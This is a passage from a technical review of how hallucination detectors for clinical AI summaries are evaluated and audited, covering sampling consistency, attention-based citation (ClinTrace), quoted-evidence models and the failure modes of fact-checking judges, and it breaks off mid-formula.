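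Darshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, found much the same split with only three samples per question. Disagreement between samples detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 when those answers varied and 0.34 to 0.55 when they mostly repeated. They warn that this comparison is partly circular too. When they kept the same two groups but measured variation in other ways, the gap shrank from at least 0.35 to between 0.08 and 0.29, but it remained for every model and question set.

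The share of hallucinations that repeated ranged from 16% to 77%, depending on the model and question set. One model could repeat the same error on a question where another model's errors varied. A clinic therefore can't assume that a sampling detector will work as well on its own scribe as it did on the model in a published test. Updating the scribe's model could also change the detector's sensitivity, even if the detector itself stays the same.

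This also suggests using a different model to check the text. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a second model's internal activations, and a larger model from a different family seemed to help most.

All these experiments tested whether an answer was true, but a clinical detector has to establish whether a source supports a claim. This difference makes consistent errors a bigger problem. A scribe that habitually adds "No history of kidney disease" to notes about blood pressure would add it to every sample, so the sentence would look stable. A summariser that finds a false diagnosis in the record would also repeat it in every sample.

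Summaries also vary for harmless reasons. Some differences between the regenerated summaries that Bodanki and colleagues compared were presumably choices about what to include. A penicillin allergy that appears in two drafts out of ten looks unstable, even if the record states it plainly.

For an auditor, the larger drawback is that a sampling detector provides only a score and alternative drafts. The drafts all come from the model being checked, and none of them is evidence about the patient.

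### Tracing the model's attention

*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinTrace, which is meant to get both a score and a passage from signals inside the model. Four of the six authors work for Oracle Health AI.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token it writes, it calculates how much weight, called attention, to give every earlier token, including those in the source. It does this in many parallel "heads" arranged in layers. The weights are normally discarded afterwards, but ClinTrace keeps them.

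It first averages the attention from each output token t to each source token i:

ā(t, i) = mean of A(t, i) over all layers and heads

It then adds up the averages within each source sentence S, and assigns the output token to the sentence with the highest total. That total is the token's confidence:

c(t) = the largest value, over all source sentences S, of Σ ā(t, i) for the tokens i in S

Suppose the scribe is writing the losartan dose. If the doctor's sentence about starting losartan has a total of 0.024 and no other sentence has more than 0.009, ClinTrace assigns the token to that sentence with a confidence of 0.024.

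A source sentence becomes a citation if a large enough share of the tokens in an output sentence point to it. The output sentence's groundedness score φ combines the confidences of its tokens, for example by taking their mean. A low φ means attention was spread thinly over the source, which Yan and colleagues treat as a warning of hallucination.

The researchers tested ClinTrace on 1,662 online consultations between doctors and patients, 257 of which included an image, and on 1,603 chest X-ray reports. Two models wrote the summaries: Qwen3-8B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with extra medical training. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the source sentences that each output sentence drew on, and these served as the reference for the citations.

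On the text-only cases, ClinTrace's citations matched the reference with an F1 of 92% for Qwen3 and 97% for HuatuoGPT on radiology reports, and 88% and 94% on consultations. Asking the models to name their own sources gave an F1 of only 29% to 42%, compared with 27% to 31% for random citations. Asking is the simplest way to get a citation, and it worked poorly here. These models are small, though, and a larger one might cite better.

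### What the groundedness score catches

ClinTrace's score detected hallucinations less reliably than its citations identified sources. The score's AUROC was 0.767 for HuatuoGPT and 0.586 for Qwen3. Yan and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which scored each output sentence by its similarity to the closest source sentence. It did about as well on HuatuoGPT (0.764) and clearly better on Qwen3 (0.697). ClinTrace's figures use whichever way of combining token confidences worked best for each model, which a hospital could not know without its own labelled data.

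The most practical result concerns withholding text. The source fully supported 61.7% of HuatuoGPT's sentences. When ClinTrace withheld the 20% with the lowest groundedness, the figure for the remaining sentences rose to 72.6%. Assuming that the ranking pools sentences from all the summaries, 1,000 sentences would divide like this:

| | Supported | Not fully supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld for review | 36 | 164 | 200 |
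| Shown as normal | 581 | 219 | 800 |
| All sentences | 617 | 383 | 1,000 |

About 82% of the flags would be correct, but the detector would catch only 43% of the unsupported sentences, and 27% of the text shown as normal would still lack full support. Withholding 60% of the text would raise sensitivity to about 80%, but would also send 295 supported sentences to a reviewer. For Qwen3, withholding text barely helped. Support rose from 62.2% to at most 65% at moderate thresholds.

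The unsupported rate of 38% is very high for a summariser, partly because Yan and colleagues counted partial support as a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 graded each sentence as supported, partially supported or unsupported. In one case, an X-ray report described the lungs as clear and the summary described "bilateral lung fields" as clear. Claude marked the summary sentence as only partially supported because the report had not mentioned both sides, but few clinicians would want to review it.

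It also marked the bare heading "IMPRESSION:" as unsupported in both of the paper's radiology examples. Both examples come from Qwen3, and the headings have groundedness scores of 0.034 and 0.035, at or near the highest in their summaries. Every such heading counts as a hallucination that ClinTrace missed. Yan and colleagues suggest that ClinTrace works better on HuatuoGPT because medical training gives attention a clearer structure. That may be right, but with only two models, the difference could also come from something else, such as how often each one writes a heading. Recalculating the AUROC without the headings would be an easy check.

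The labels have had little human review. The team inspected 100 sentences by hand and describes the agreement as in line with earlier work, but gives no rate. The labelled set has 3,000 HuatuoGPT sentences from 3,265 documents, so it can't include every summary. Some figures are also inconsistent. Qwen3's reported support rate is 58% for sentences with correct citations and 42% for those without, which cannot average to the overall 62.2%.

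Sentence position could also explain the score's success. Groundedness tends to fall from the first sentence of a summary to the last, and models often add their own medical reasoning at the end. In one consultation, the summary ended by linking the patient's infertility to polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody had mentioned. This sentence had the lowest score, but a rule that always flagged the last sentence would also have caught it. Comparing ClinTrace with that rule would show how much the attention itself contributes.

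### Why attention to a passage is not support

A model's attention can identify the passage a claim is about without showing whether the claim is correct. For example, a model that writes the wrong losartan dose would probably attend strongly to the sentence in which the doctor gave the right one. ClinTrace would then cite that sentence and give the claim a high groundedness score, even though the sentence contradicts it.

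A chest X-ray example has this problem. The report described fluid around both lungs, which had decreased on the right and was unchanged on the left. The summary merged the two as "stable or decreased", which Claude Opus 4.6 marked as only partially supported. That sentence had a groundedness score of 0.022, and so did the next one, which correctly described the heart and the centre of the chest as unchanged.

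The results for HuatuoGPT support the same conclusion. When ClinTrace cited exactly the right source sentences, the source fully supported the output only 63% of the time, compared with 42% when the citations were wrong. Full support was therefore more likely with a correct citation, but far from guaranteed.

Attention also doesn't prove that a passage influenced the output. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions are "correlational, not causal". Averaging over all attention heads mixes heads that carry medical content with heads that track grammar or position, and a large average weight doesn't show what the model did with the information.

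ClinTrace could still help find the passage that a judge or a clinician should read. But it needs the model's attention weights, which a hospital usually can't access if it uses a commercial model through an online service.

### Does a quoted passage support the claim?

A developer can train a model to quote its evidence, so that no one has to infer the citation from attention. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChestPheNoT* with small models that run on a hospital's own computers. ChestPheNoT reads a chest X-ray report and lists which of 13 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, the report mentions. It labels each finding present, absent or uncertain and quotes the supporting text, in effect citing a passage for each claim it makes about the report.

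The system reads each report five times and keeps a finding only if at least three readings agree on its status. Software then looks for each quotation in the report, expands it to the full sentence and discards quotations it can't find. More than 99% of the final quotations could be found in the report. This is largely because of the software, but the model's raw quotations were nearly as accurate. On reports from the hospital whose data the team had used for training, 99.9% of the raw quotations were exact copies.

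A quotation can be genuine but irrelevant. To test relevance, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the finding, its status and the quotation, without the rest of the report, and asked whether the quotation supported the claim. On 200 reports from another institution, GPT-4.1 classified 89% of the quotations for present findings as supporting the claim, 96% for absent findings and only 42% for uncertain ones.

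The 42% figure partly reflects different definitions of uncertainty. About two-thirds of the evidence for uncertain findings consisted of words such as "stable" or "unchanged". The human annotators' scheme counts these words as uncertain because a report that calls a finding unchanged may not state whether it is present. But GPT-4.1 was instructed that such words were not enough evidence. ChestPheNoT could therefore assign the status that the annotators' scheme required, quote the supporting words, and still have the quotation rejected. Auditors who find a low acceptance rate should compare the two sets of instructions before retraining the model.

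Yu and colleagues combine these tests in a measure they call auditable F1. A finding earns credit only if its status matches the human label, its quotation is locatable and the judge accepts the quotation. Recall is the number of credited findings divided by the number that the annotators labelled. Precision is the same number divided by the number that the system reported. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The final score is the plain average over the three statuses. These are the results for the largest version of ChestPheNoT, with 3 billion parameters:

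| Status | Quotations accepted | Recall | Precision | Auditable F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 89% | 81.1% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| Absent | 96% | 27.1% | 89.7% | 41.6% |
| Uncertain | 42% | 12.5% | 33.7% | 18.2% |
| Average | | | | 47.5% |

The evidence for absent findings was excellent, but the system got credit for only 96 of the 354 that the annotators had labelled. The acceptance rate doesn't reflect this shortfall because it covers only findings that the system reported, so a tool could quote perfect evidence for every finding it lists and still omit most of the important ones.

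The specially trained 3-billion-parameter model averaged 47.5%, well above the 28.4% of the same model without that training and close to the 48.2% of Qwen2.5-72B, a general model about 24 times its size. These results come from one judge and 200 reports, and no radiologist has yet reviewed the quotations.

GPT-4.1 also received each quotation without the surrounding text. That is a fair test of whether the quoted words are enough on their own, but it can't show whether another sentence changes their meaning. In the thumb spica case, a quotation of the clinician's first suggestion would seem to support the note because it would leave out the later correction.

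### Did the model use the passage it cites?

A citation can support a claim even if it played no part in how the model reached that claim. In ChestPheNoT's training data, for example, an older program called CheXbert supplied the status of each finding, and a separate language model then searched the report for text to justify that status. The second stage of training rewarded correct statuses and valid formatting but not good evidence, and the share of acceptable quotations barely changed. This training doesn't ensure that ChestPheNoT bases its answers on the sentences it quotes, though it may well do so.

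A clinician who wants to know whether a patient has diabetes needs a passage that supports the diagnosis, and it doesn't matter much whether the model used it. Someone investigating an error needs a causally faithful citation, one that identifies what produced the claim. Suppose a summariser tends to add diabetes whenever a record mentions metformin, and a separate tool then finds a clinic letter that confirms the diagnosis. The citation is sound for this patient, but the next patient may take metformin for something else, and the same tendency will produce a false diagnosis.

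An auditor can test for causal faithfulness by changing the passage and running the model again. If the doctor's "50 mg" becomes "25 mg" in the transcript and the note changes with it, the model took the dose from there. If the note still gives 100 mg, the dose came from something else. Because outputs vary anyway, the auditor would need to run each version several times and compare how often the dose changed.

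Copied text in hospital records makes this test harder. Deleting one mention of diabetes may have no effect if six copies remain, even if the model used the one it cited. The auditor would have to change every copy and remove indirect evidence, such as a metformin prescription.

Few clinics will do this for routine flags. Checking the passages in the audit record is easier. A reviewer can't tell from them which of 50 facts the judge relied on, but if the sentence with the correct dose is missing, the judge cannot have used it.

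## When a detector is wrong, was the evidence missing, misplaced or misread?

Suppose a patient leaves hospital in June 2026, and the model-written summary of the stay contains the claim "Warfarin stopped for bleeding." Three notes in the patient's record mention stopping the drug:

- 12 March 2024, during an earlier admission: "Warfarin stopped because of bleeding." The patient's GP later restarted it.
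- 3 June 2026: "Warfarin held for colonoscopy."
- 6 June 2026: "Warfarin stopped because of bleeding."

The 6 June note confirms the statement, so the correct verdict is "supported". A detector can go wrong at six points before reaching that verdict.

| Fault | What the audit record shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bad splitting | The claim differs in meaning from the original sentence | Change the splitter's instructions, or check the whole sentence as well |
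| Missing evidence: not in the source | No deciding passage reached the judge, and a search of the whole source by hand finds none | Add the missing documents, or ask the clinician |
| Missing evidence: not retrieved | The source contains the deciding passage, but the judge did not receive it | Retrieve more passages, improve the search, remove near-duplicates |
| Misplaced evidence | The cited passage belongs to another patient, date, admission or guideline version, or does not bear on the claim | Filter the search, and give the judge the date and origin of each passage |
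| Misread evidence | The judge received the deciding passage, but its verdict does not follow from it | Change the judge or its instructions; compare numbers and dates in code |
| Correct verdict overturned | The judge's own verdict is right and the final one is wrong | Correct or remove the rule that changed it |

As well as the original sentence, the audit record has to include the judge's verdict before any rule changed it.

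### Before the judge reads anything

Splitting a claim can remove the part that most needs checking. A splitter might turn the warfarin claim into "The patient stopped taking warfarin" and "The patient had bleeding". Both are supported, but neither includes the reason for stopping. If the doctors had stopped the drug because the patient kept falling, and the patient had also had a nosebleed, a summary that blamed the bleeding would pass both checks. The splitter that Chung and colleagues used made the opposite error with the echocardiogram, adding a link that was not in the summary.

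Sometimes the source has no passage that would settle whether the statement is supported. The ward may have written the 6 June note in a system that the detector can't search, or a doctor may have made the decision at the bedside and never written it down. No change to the search or the judge would help. Someone has to look through the patient's whole record to distinguish this from a failed search, because the audit record lists only what the judge received.

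A failed search could produce a false alarm like this one. Retrieval returns the 3 June note and several near-copies of it, but not the 6 June note. The judge labels the statement "contradicted", citing that staff held warfarin for a colonoscopy. That verdict is reasonable given those passages, and a better judge would probably reach it too. Hospital records probably cause many errors of this kind, since VeriFact's agreement with clinicians was still rising at 50 retrieved facts per claim.

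The 3 June note would rank high in almost any search because it has the right patient, drug and week. *SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a method for deciding whether retrieved passages justify an answer. It separates relevance from sufficiency because a passage can mention everything in a claim without showing whether the claim is true.

### The right verdict from the wrong admission

Suppose retrieval returns the 2024 note, and the judge cites it and marks the claim "supported". The verdict is correct, so it counts as a success in any accuracy score. But the note is two years old and concerns a different bleed. If doctors had only held warfarin for the colonoscopy this time, the same system would probably have retrieved the same note and passed a false claim.

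Auditors who check only wrong verdicts will miss this fault, so they also need to check the citations for a sample of correct verdicts.

Searching only the current admission would remove the evidence for any claim about the patient's history, and VeriFact did better when it searched all admissions. Restricting the search makes more sense for claims that are clearly about the current stay. For other claims, the judge needs the date of each passage and has to use it.

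*CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that builds timelines of mental health care from patients' notes, and compares a judge's findings with a full human review of 52 notes. The reviewers found 608 dating errors and the judge found 602. However, 175 of the errors the reviewers found were long-standing facts, usually drugs the patient already took, that had been given a date from the current admission. The judge missed 169 of those, so comparing only the totals would have overstated how well it checked dates.

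*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) sorts flagged claims into true hallucinations, verifier errors, claims supported by an outside source, and claims that follow a different guideline version. A claim that follows an earlier edition may need a different correction from a fabricated one.

### The right passage, misread

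In the next case, the judge receives both June notes. It again gives the verdict "contradicted", with the reason that staff held warfarin for a colonoscopy. This is a misreading, since staff held the drug on 3 June and a doctor stopped it on 6 June. The verdict and the written reason are the same as in the false alarm from the failed search, so only the list of passages shows that this time the judge had the 6 June note and didn't use it properly.

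A judge can also be too strict. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, studied a system that checks peer reviewers' comments against the scientific papers they discuss. In one test they took the claims from the papers themselves, so every claim was supported. They inspected 150 errors by hand, 30 from each of five judges. In 83 cases the judge had the right passage but did not label the claim supported because some detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word. In 54 the judge had not received the passage, and the other 13 outputs were unreadable. The test had no unsupported claims, so it can't show how often the judges would have missed one.

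An overly strict judge can be corrected by specifying which inferences it may make, and in a clinic that is partly a medical decision. For example, "held" usually means that staff expect to restart a drug, while "stopped" may mean permanently. Clinicians need to decide whether a note that warfarin was "held" supports a claim that it was "stopped", because a judge without instructions will apply its default interpretation.

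### When a rule changes the verdict

Some detectors apply fixed rules to the judge's output. A rule might block a "supported" verdict whenever the retrieved notes give different reasons for the same event. A judge could read both June notes correctly and mark the warfarin claim "supported", but the rule would change the verdict to "not addressed" because one note mentions a colonoscopy and the other mentions bleeding. If the audit record contained only the final verdict, the judge would appear to have misread the notes.

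*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a clinical checker made largely of such rules. It compares numbers, dates, negations and other features of each statement with the patient's record, and marks the statement "Not Supported" if it fails any check. One example of a negation conflict is "no evidence of pneumonia" in a summary and "treated for pneumonia" in the record, though both can be true of a patient whose pneumonia has cleared. Each added rule is another chance for a false alarm, so auditors need to count how many verdicts each rule corrected and how many it made wrong.

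### The replay test

An auditor can often locate the fault by giving the judge the deciding passage and checking whether the verdict changes. Someone first has to read the source to find that passage, and this is the slowest step. The judge, its instructions and its settings must be the same as in the audit record.

If the judge did not receive that passage, the auditor substitutes it for the lowest-ranked one and runs the judge again. In the failed-search example, the auditor would add the 6 June note. If the verdict changed from "contradicted" to "supported", that would mean the search caused the false alarm. If the verdict stayed the same, the judge would have misread the note anyway, and fixing the search would not be enough.

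If the judge already had the passage, the auditor can rerun the judge with only that passage. A correct verdict then suggests that the other passages caused the error, perhaps because the judge failed to identify which of two notes was later. A wrong verdict means the judge misreads the passage even without the others present.

Adding the deciding passage does not help when the verdict is right but the citation is wrong, as with the 2024 note. In that case, the auditor should give the judge only the old note, its date and the dates of the current stay. The verdict should be "not addressed". If it is still "supported", the judge is not accounting for which admission the note comes from.

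*SURE-RAG* similarly tests whether the label changes from supported to insufficient when one necessary passage is removed. In a trivia example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge without search results accepted the claim that Chad's flag was a plain green rectangle, but corrected its verdict when given results about Libya's old flag. Where retrieval did not correct a verdict, the causes included search results that lacked the answer and judges that were wrong even when the results contained it.

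One rerun is not enough, because a judge can return different verdicts on identical input. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) sent each of 293 requests to the same judge twice, with its randomness set to zero, and 20 verdicts changed. They suspect that text stored from earlier requests affected the output, but did not confirm it. The auditor should therefore run each version several times, as when testing whether a model used its cited passage. If the original passages already give "supported" in two runs out of five, a single "supported" after adding the 6 June note is very weak evidence that the note changed the verdict.

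### Errors that a better search would not fix

Pavlíček and colleagues traced evidence through a complete fact-checking system to see where its errors arose. They used non-clinical claims from three public collections: FEVER and FEVER 2.0, whose claims are based on Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. Human annotators had already identified evidence for 228 of the 293 claims, so the researchers could check whether that evidence reached the judge, a small model with 9 billion parameters that read at most eight passages per claim.

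The researchers first made the search very easy by limiting it to passages that the annotators had selected, about 50 for each Wikipedia collection and no more than ten for each AVeriTeC claim. A single search returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims. The system still got 62 claims wrong, and the judge had all the evidence for 56 of them.

The most common error, with 34 cases, was to answer "not enough information" (not addressed) when the annotators considered the claim supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the judge had received the complete evidence. The judge itself answered "not enough information" in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict ("supported" or "refuted" in 16 cases, "conflicting evidence" in two), which a rule then changed to "not enough information".

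In ten of those 18 cases, a rule changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In the other eight, the judge's verdict was already wrong, and in five of these it contradicted the judge's own reasoning. One of the five concerned the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge had a sentence that describes the holiday as honouring exactly that, and it concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch but could only replace the verdict with "not enough information". Taking the verdict from the judge's own assessment of the passage would have given the right answer in all five cases.

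The most harmful rule required a second check for claims about what somebody had said. Any word on a list of verbs triggered it, so it also ran on a claim that "35% of revenue goes to states", where "states" is a noun. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. By contrast, a rule about conflicting evidence changed five wrong verdicts and corrected three of them.

Some of the judge's abstentions seem defensible. For instance, it declined to conclude that a film was not horror just because it was described as science fiction, and many films are both. In other cases, it failed to check a percentage by dividing one number by another. The researchers used Claude to sort the abstentions into these types, and nobody checked the sorting independently, but the split between 15 abstentions and 18 overturned verdicts comes directly from the saved outputs.

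They also gave identical passages to ten judges from eight model families. The rules lowered the number of correct verdicts for seven judges, raised it for two and made no net difference for one. A hospital that changes its judge should therefore retest its rules, even if nobody has edited them.

### What happens in a larger collection

Pavlíček and colleagues then let the system search everything: 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia, and 55 million from archived web pages for AVeriTeC. Accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. For the 228 claims with evidence, the errors arose in these places:

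| Where the evidence was when the verdict was wrong | Selected passages | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but cut before reaching the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Complete evidence reached the judge | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. For AVeriTeC in the full collections, the researchers could check only whether some passage from each cited web page was retrieved, not whether it was the right one. The table also doesn't show that missing evidence caused an error, because another page might have provided equally good evidence.

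The two Wikipedia collections are more informative. The system was right on 101 of the 128 claims with evidence whether it searched a few dozen passages or 20.8 million. Almost all the loss in accuracy came from the 65 claims whose correct answer was "not enough information". The system got 49 of these right with the small collections but only 14 with the full Wikipedia. The small collections contained nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, so abstaining was easy. The full Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and the judge usually treated them as enough to decide the claim. Nobody checked whether some of those decisions were justified, so some of the labels may be wrong.

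This result probably matters more for health records than the 226 out of 228. Many clinical hallucinations are claims that the record does not address, and a long record contains something related to almost any of them. For example, a judge that receives three years of normal kidney tests may well call "No history of kidney disease" supported, although no clinician has recorded asking about it. Larger searches could therefore reduce false alarms but increase misses, and a hospital would notice only if its test set contained enough claims that the record does not address.

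A hospital can readily use the same method by saving the passages, the judge's verdict and the final verdict for each claim, then counting how many errors arise at each step. The proportion of errors at each step won't carry over from Wikipedia, because a patient's record commonly has three accounts of similar events on different dates and Wikipedia rarely does. Clinicians would also have to find the deciding passage for every claim in the audit, since a hospital has no annotators who have already done so. Finally, the researchers had used the same 293 claims while developing their system, and most of the results come from one small judge.

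Their results on repeated searching need similar caution. Letting the model decide whether to search again recovered little of the accuracy lost in the full collections. In a hospital, a second search might do better if it targeted a known gap. For example, if the first search showed that staff had paused warfarin, the second could look for later notes about it.

### Quoting the evidence before judging

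*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that listens to a conversation and checks spoken claims against official rules. Of its 289 test claims, 148 are clinical, and all of those are about allergies. The team wrote the claims themselves, and no clinician has reviewed the labels. ClaimGate checks the clinical claims against drug labels and public guidance from US health agencies, so it has not been tested against patient records. The other 141 claims are about traffic law, and the most detailed results are for those.

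ClaimGate got 28 of the traffic claims wrong. In 23 of these, it answered "not covered" when the rules settled the claim, and 13 of those 23 errors followed a failed search. The other five were what Forcha and colleagues call serious errors, in which the system called a true claim false or the reverse.

They then ran what was in effect a replay test on the whole set, making sure the deciding rule was always among the five that the judge received. Correct verdicts rose from 113 to 121, but serious errors also rose, from five to seven, a difference that could easily be chance. Better retrieval would therefore make ClaimGate answer more often, but there is no sign that it would prevent the most dangerous mistakes.

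Changing the judge's output did reduce serious errors, from 13 to five. The judge previously gave its verdict directly. Now it first restates the claim as a plain rule, keeping every "not", "only" and number. It then chooses one of the retrieved rules, quotes the deciding words, and reports whether the rule matches the claim. Software turns that answer into the verdict. Serious errors fell mostly because the judge made fewer mistakes on negative claims such as "you don't need...". Since several things changed at once, the quotation may not account for all of the improvement.

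For a hallucination detector, it matters which kind of error fell. These counts, calculated from the reported results, treat both "contradicted" and "not covered" as flags:

| Traffic-law claims | Verdict given directly | Quotation first |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, out of 66 supported claims | 16 | 8 |
| Misses, out of 75 unsupported claims | 3 | 4 |

False alarms halved, but misses did not decrease. In one remaining miss, the claim gave the speed limit in a Texas alley as 30 miles per hour. The judge quoted the correct rule, "15 miles per hour in an alley", but still reported a match. Forcha and colleagues point out that software could compare the two numbers. The same check would catch the wrong losartan dose.

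On the allergy claims, ClaimGate was right 87.8% of the time and made five serious errors. Forcing the correct passage into the evidence raised accuracy only to 89.2% and still left five. In four of the original five errors, the judge had found the right passage but quoted the wrong sentence from it. For the claim that a mild cold is no reason to skip a vaccine, it quoted a precaution about "moderate or severe illness". Comparing numbers would not catch this mismatch, but a clinician who sees the quotation beside the claim should spot it in seconds.

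## What does a claim-by-claim audit of a detector find?

The ClaimGate team wrote its own test claims, whereas Masimov and colleagues looked for errors in a model's answers to 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines. They ran a detector over the answers and checked by hand all 606 flags from the detector's first pass.

The European Society of Cardiology published the guidelines between 2021 and 2025. They cover valve disease, atrial fibrillation, diseases of the heart muscle, and prevention. One hundred of the questions describe a patient and draw on 89 real cases from published reports, while the other 60 ask for specific facts. A practising internist reviewed every question and corrected 40.

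The source was 627 records made from the guidelines. The researchers encoded the tables and figures by hand and compared each one with the original PDF, so a claim that contradicts a record also contradicts the guideline.

### From answer to verdict

GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from memory, in six or seven sentences and without hedging. The detector used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to split the answer into claims. It excluded claims about the individual patient, since no guideline could confirm them. It then compared each remaining claim with five retrieved passages and labelled it "supported", "refuted" (contradicted) or "unverifiable" (not addressed).

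Only claims that the guidelines contradicted counted as flagged. A claim that the guidelines do not address would pass, so this detector was not designed to catch that kind of hallucination.

GPT-5.4 then rewrote the flagged claims, and the detector checked the new answer, for up to three rounds. The team ran each of four search setups three times, which gave 1,920 checked answers. Model fees for the whole project came to $51.82, not counting the hours people spent on the audit.

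### What the 606 flags were

The audit put each flag into one of four classes. The examples in this table are invented and assume that the current guideline recommends an operation once a certain measurement reaches 50 mm.

| Class | Flags | Distinct claims | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 59 | The answer says 60 mm, which no edition has ever given |
| Verifier error | 235 | 75 | The answer says 50 mm, but the detector compares it with a passage that gives 45 mm for a different group of patients |
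| Correct by another source | 50 | 18 | The answer adds a follow-up interval from an American guideline, which the European ones do not mention |
| Another guideline version | 37 | 8 | The answer says 55 mm, the figure in the previous edition |

The detector's precision was between 44.7% and 50.6%, depending on the search set-up, when only true hallucinations counted as correct flags. Counting every flag as a hallucination would therefore give a total about twice the number of true hallucinations the detector found.

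Precision is even lower when each claim counts once. With four set-ups and three runs, the detector had up to 12 chances to flag the same claim, and the 606 flags came from 160 distinct claims. Of these, 59 (37%) were true hallucinations. Counting every flag gives higher precision because the detector flagged each true hallucination about five times on average and each verifier error about three times.

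The narrow definition of a correct flag makes the detector look worse than it might in a clinic. A doctor would want to know that a claim follows an old edition and contradicts the current one. A claim that only an American guideline supports has no support in the European source, although the right verdict was "not addressed". If both classes count as correct flags, precision rises to 61% counted by flag, or 53% counted by distinct claim. The other 39% of flags were false alarms.

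Most of the true hallucinations were close to what the guideline says but wrong in a detail. In 25 of the 59, the answer got a number wrong, such as a threshold or a dose. Another 14 changed the strength or direction of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Eight gave the wrong formal grade for a recommendation or its evidence, six applied a statement to the wrong group of patients, and six cited part of a guideline for something it does not contain.

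*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system with higher precision. In tests on four sets of questions about cancer and neurology, 66% to 100% of its flags were correct, and it caught 46% to 78% of the incorrect claims. The two systems' figures are not directly comparable, partly because this one was given guideline passages when it wrote the answers. Adding four worked examples to each of the judge's prompts lowered precision from 95% to 61% and raised sensitivity from 44% to 78%.

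### Smaller passages and narrower searches

Masimov and colleagues first divided the guidelines into 525 large passages, many of them whole tables. They then made 1,035 smaller ones, in which each recommendation stood alone with its grade. Two other set-ups also used the small passages, but one searched only the relevant guideline and the other searched only its relevant sections. The per-run averages below are calculated from the reported counts.

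| Search set-up | Flags | True hallucinations among them | Precision | Distinct hallucinations caught in one run (average) | Caught in any of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 21 | 42 |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 22 | 42 |
| Small passages, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 22 | 43 |
| Small passages, right sections | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 24 | 47 |

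With smaller passages, the detector produced more correct flags but did not catch a larger number of distinct hallucinations over three runs. Searching only the right sections gave the best results on every measure. But with about 150 flags per set-up, a six-point difference in precision could easily be due to chance.

The section filter also relied on labels that a clinic would not have, which showed the sections the researchers had used to write each question. In a clinic, a person or a program would have to choose the section first, and a wrong choice would hide the deciding passage from the judge.

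### Variation between runs

A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct hallucinations. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. More than half of those were flagged in only one run, and about 12% in all three. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running the system three times where sensitivity matters, at a cost of a few cents per question.

That advice depends on what changed between runs. The paper describes a single initial answer per question in one place but implies a new answer for each run in another. If GPT-5.4 did write new answers, the recall figures count errors as missed in runs whose answers never contained them. A clinic has only one note to check, so running the detector on it three times might help much less.

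Judges can give different verdicts on identical input. Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) had GPT-4.1-mini, the model that Masimov and colleagues used as their detector, compare each pair of answers 50 times. On average, 13.9% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at zero temperature and found that how often verdicts changed varied widely between models. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Both this study and Yagubyan's asked which of two answers was better, which is a different task from checking a claim, and Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers.

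Variation of this size probably doesn't explain the cardiology results by itself. A detector that flagged a given error 86% of the time would flag it in all three runs about 64% of the time, far more than the 12% in the study. Either the answers changed, or many of the hallucinations were borderline cases for the judge.

Repeated runs also accumulate false alarms, but requiring search set-ups to agree can limit them. Of the claims flagged under all four set-ups, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. Requiring at least three set-ups to agree gave a precision of 50.7% and kept 64.4% of the 59 hallucinations. But each set-up had three runs in which to flag a claim, so this rule needs 12 runs in all.

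### Agreement between two judges

To test the detector's verdicts, Masimov and colleagues gave 906 of them to a second judge, GPT-5.4, with the same retrieved passages. The sample was all 606 flagged claims (those labelled "contradicted") and 300 labelled "supported".

| | Second judge flags | Second judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged | 383 | 223 | 606 |
| Detector passed | 11 | 289 | 300 |
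| Total | 394 | 512 | 906 |

The judges agreed on 672 claims, or 74.2%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

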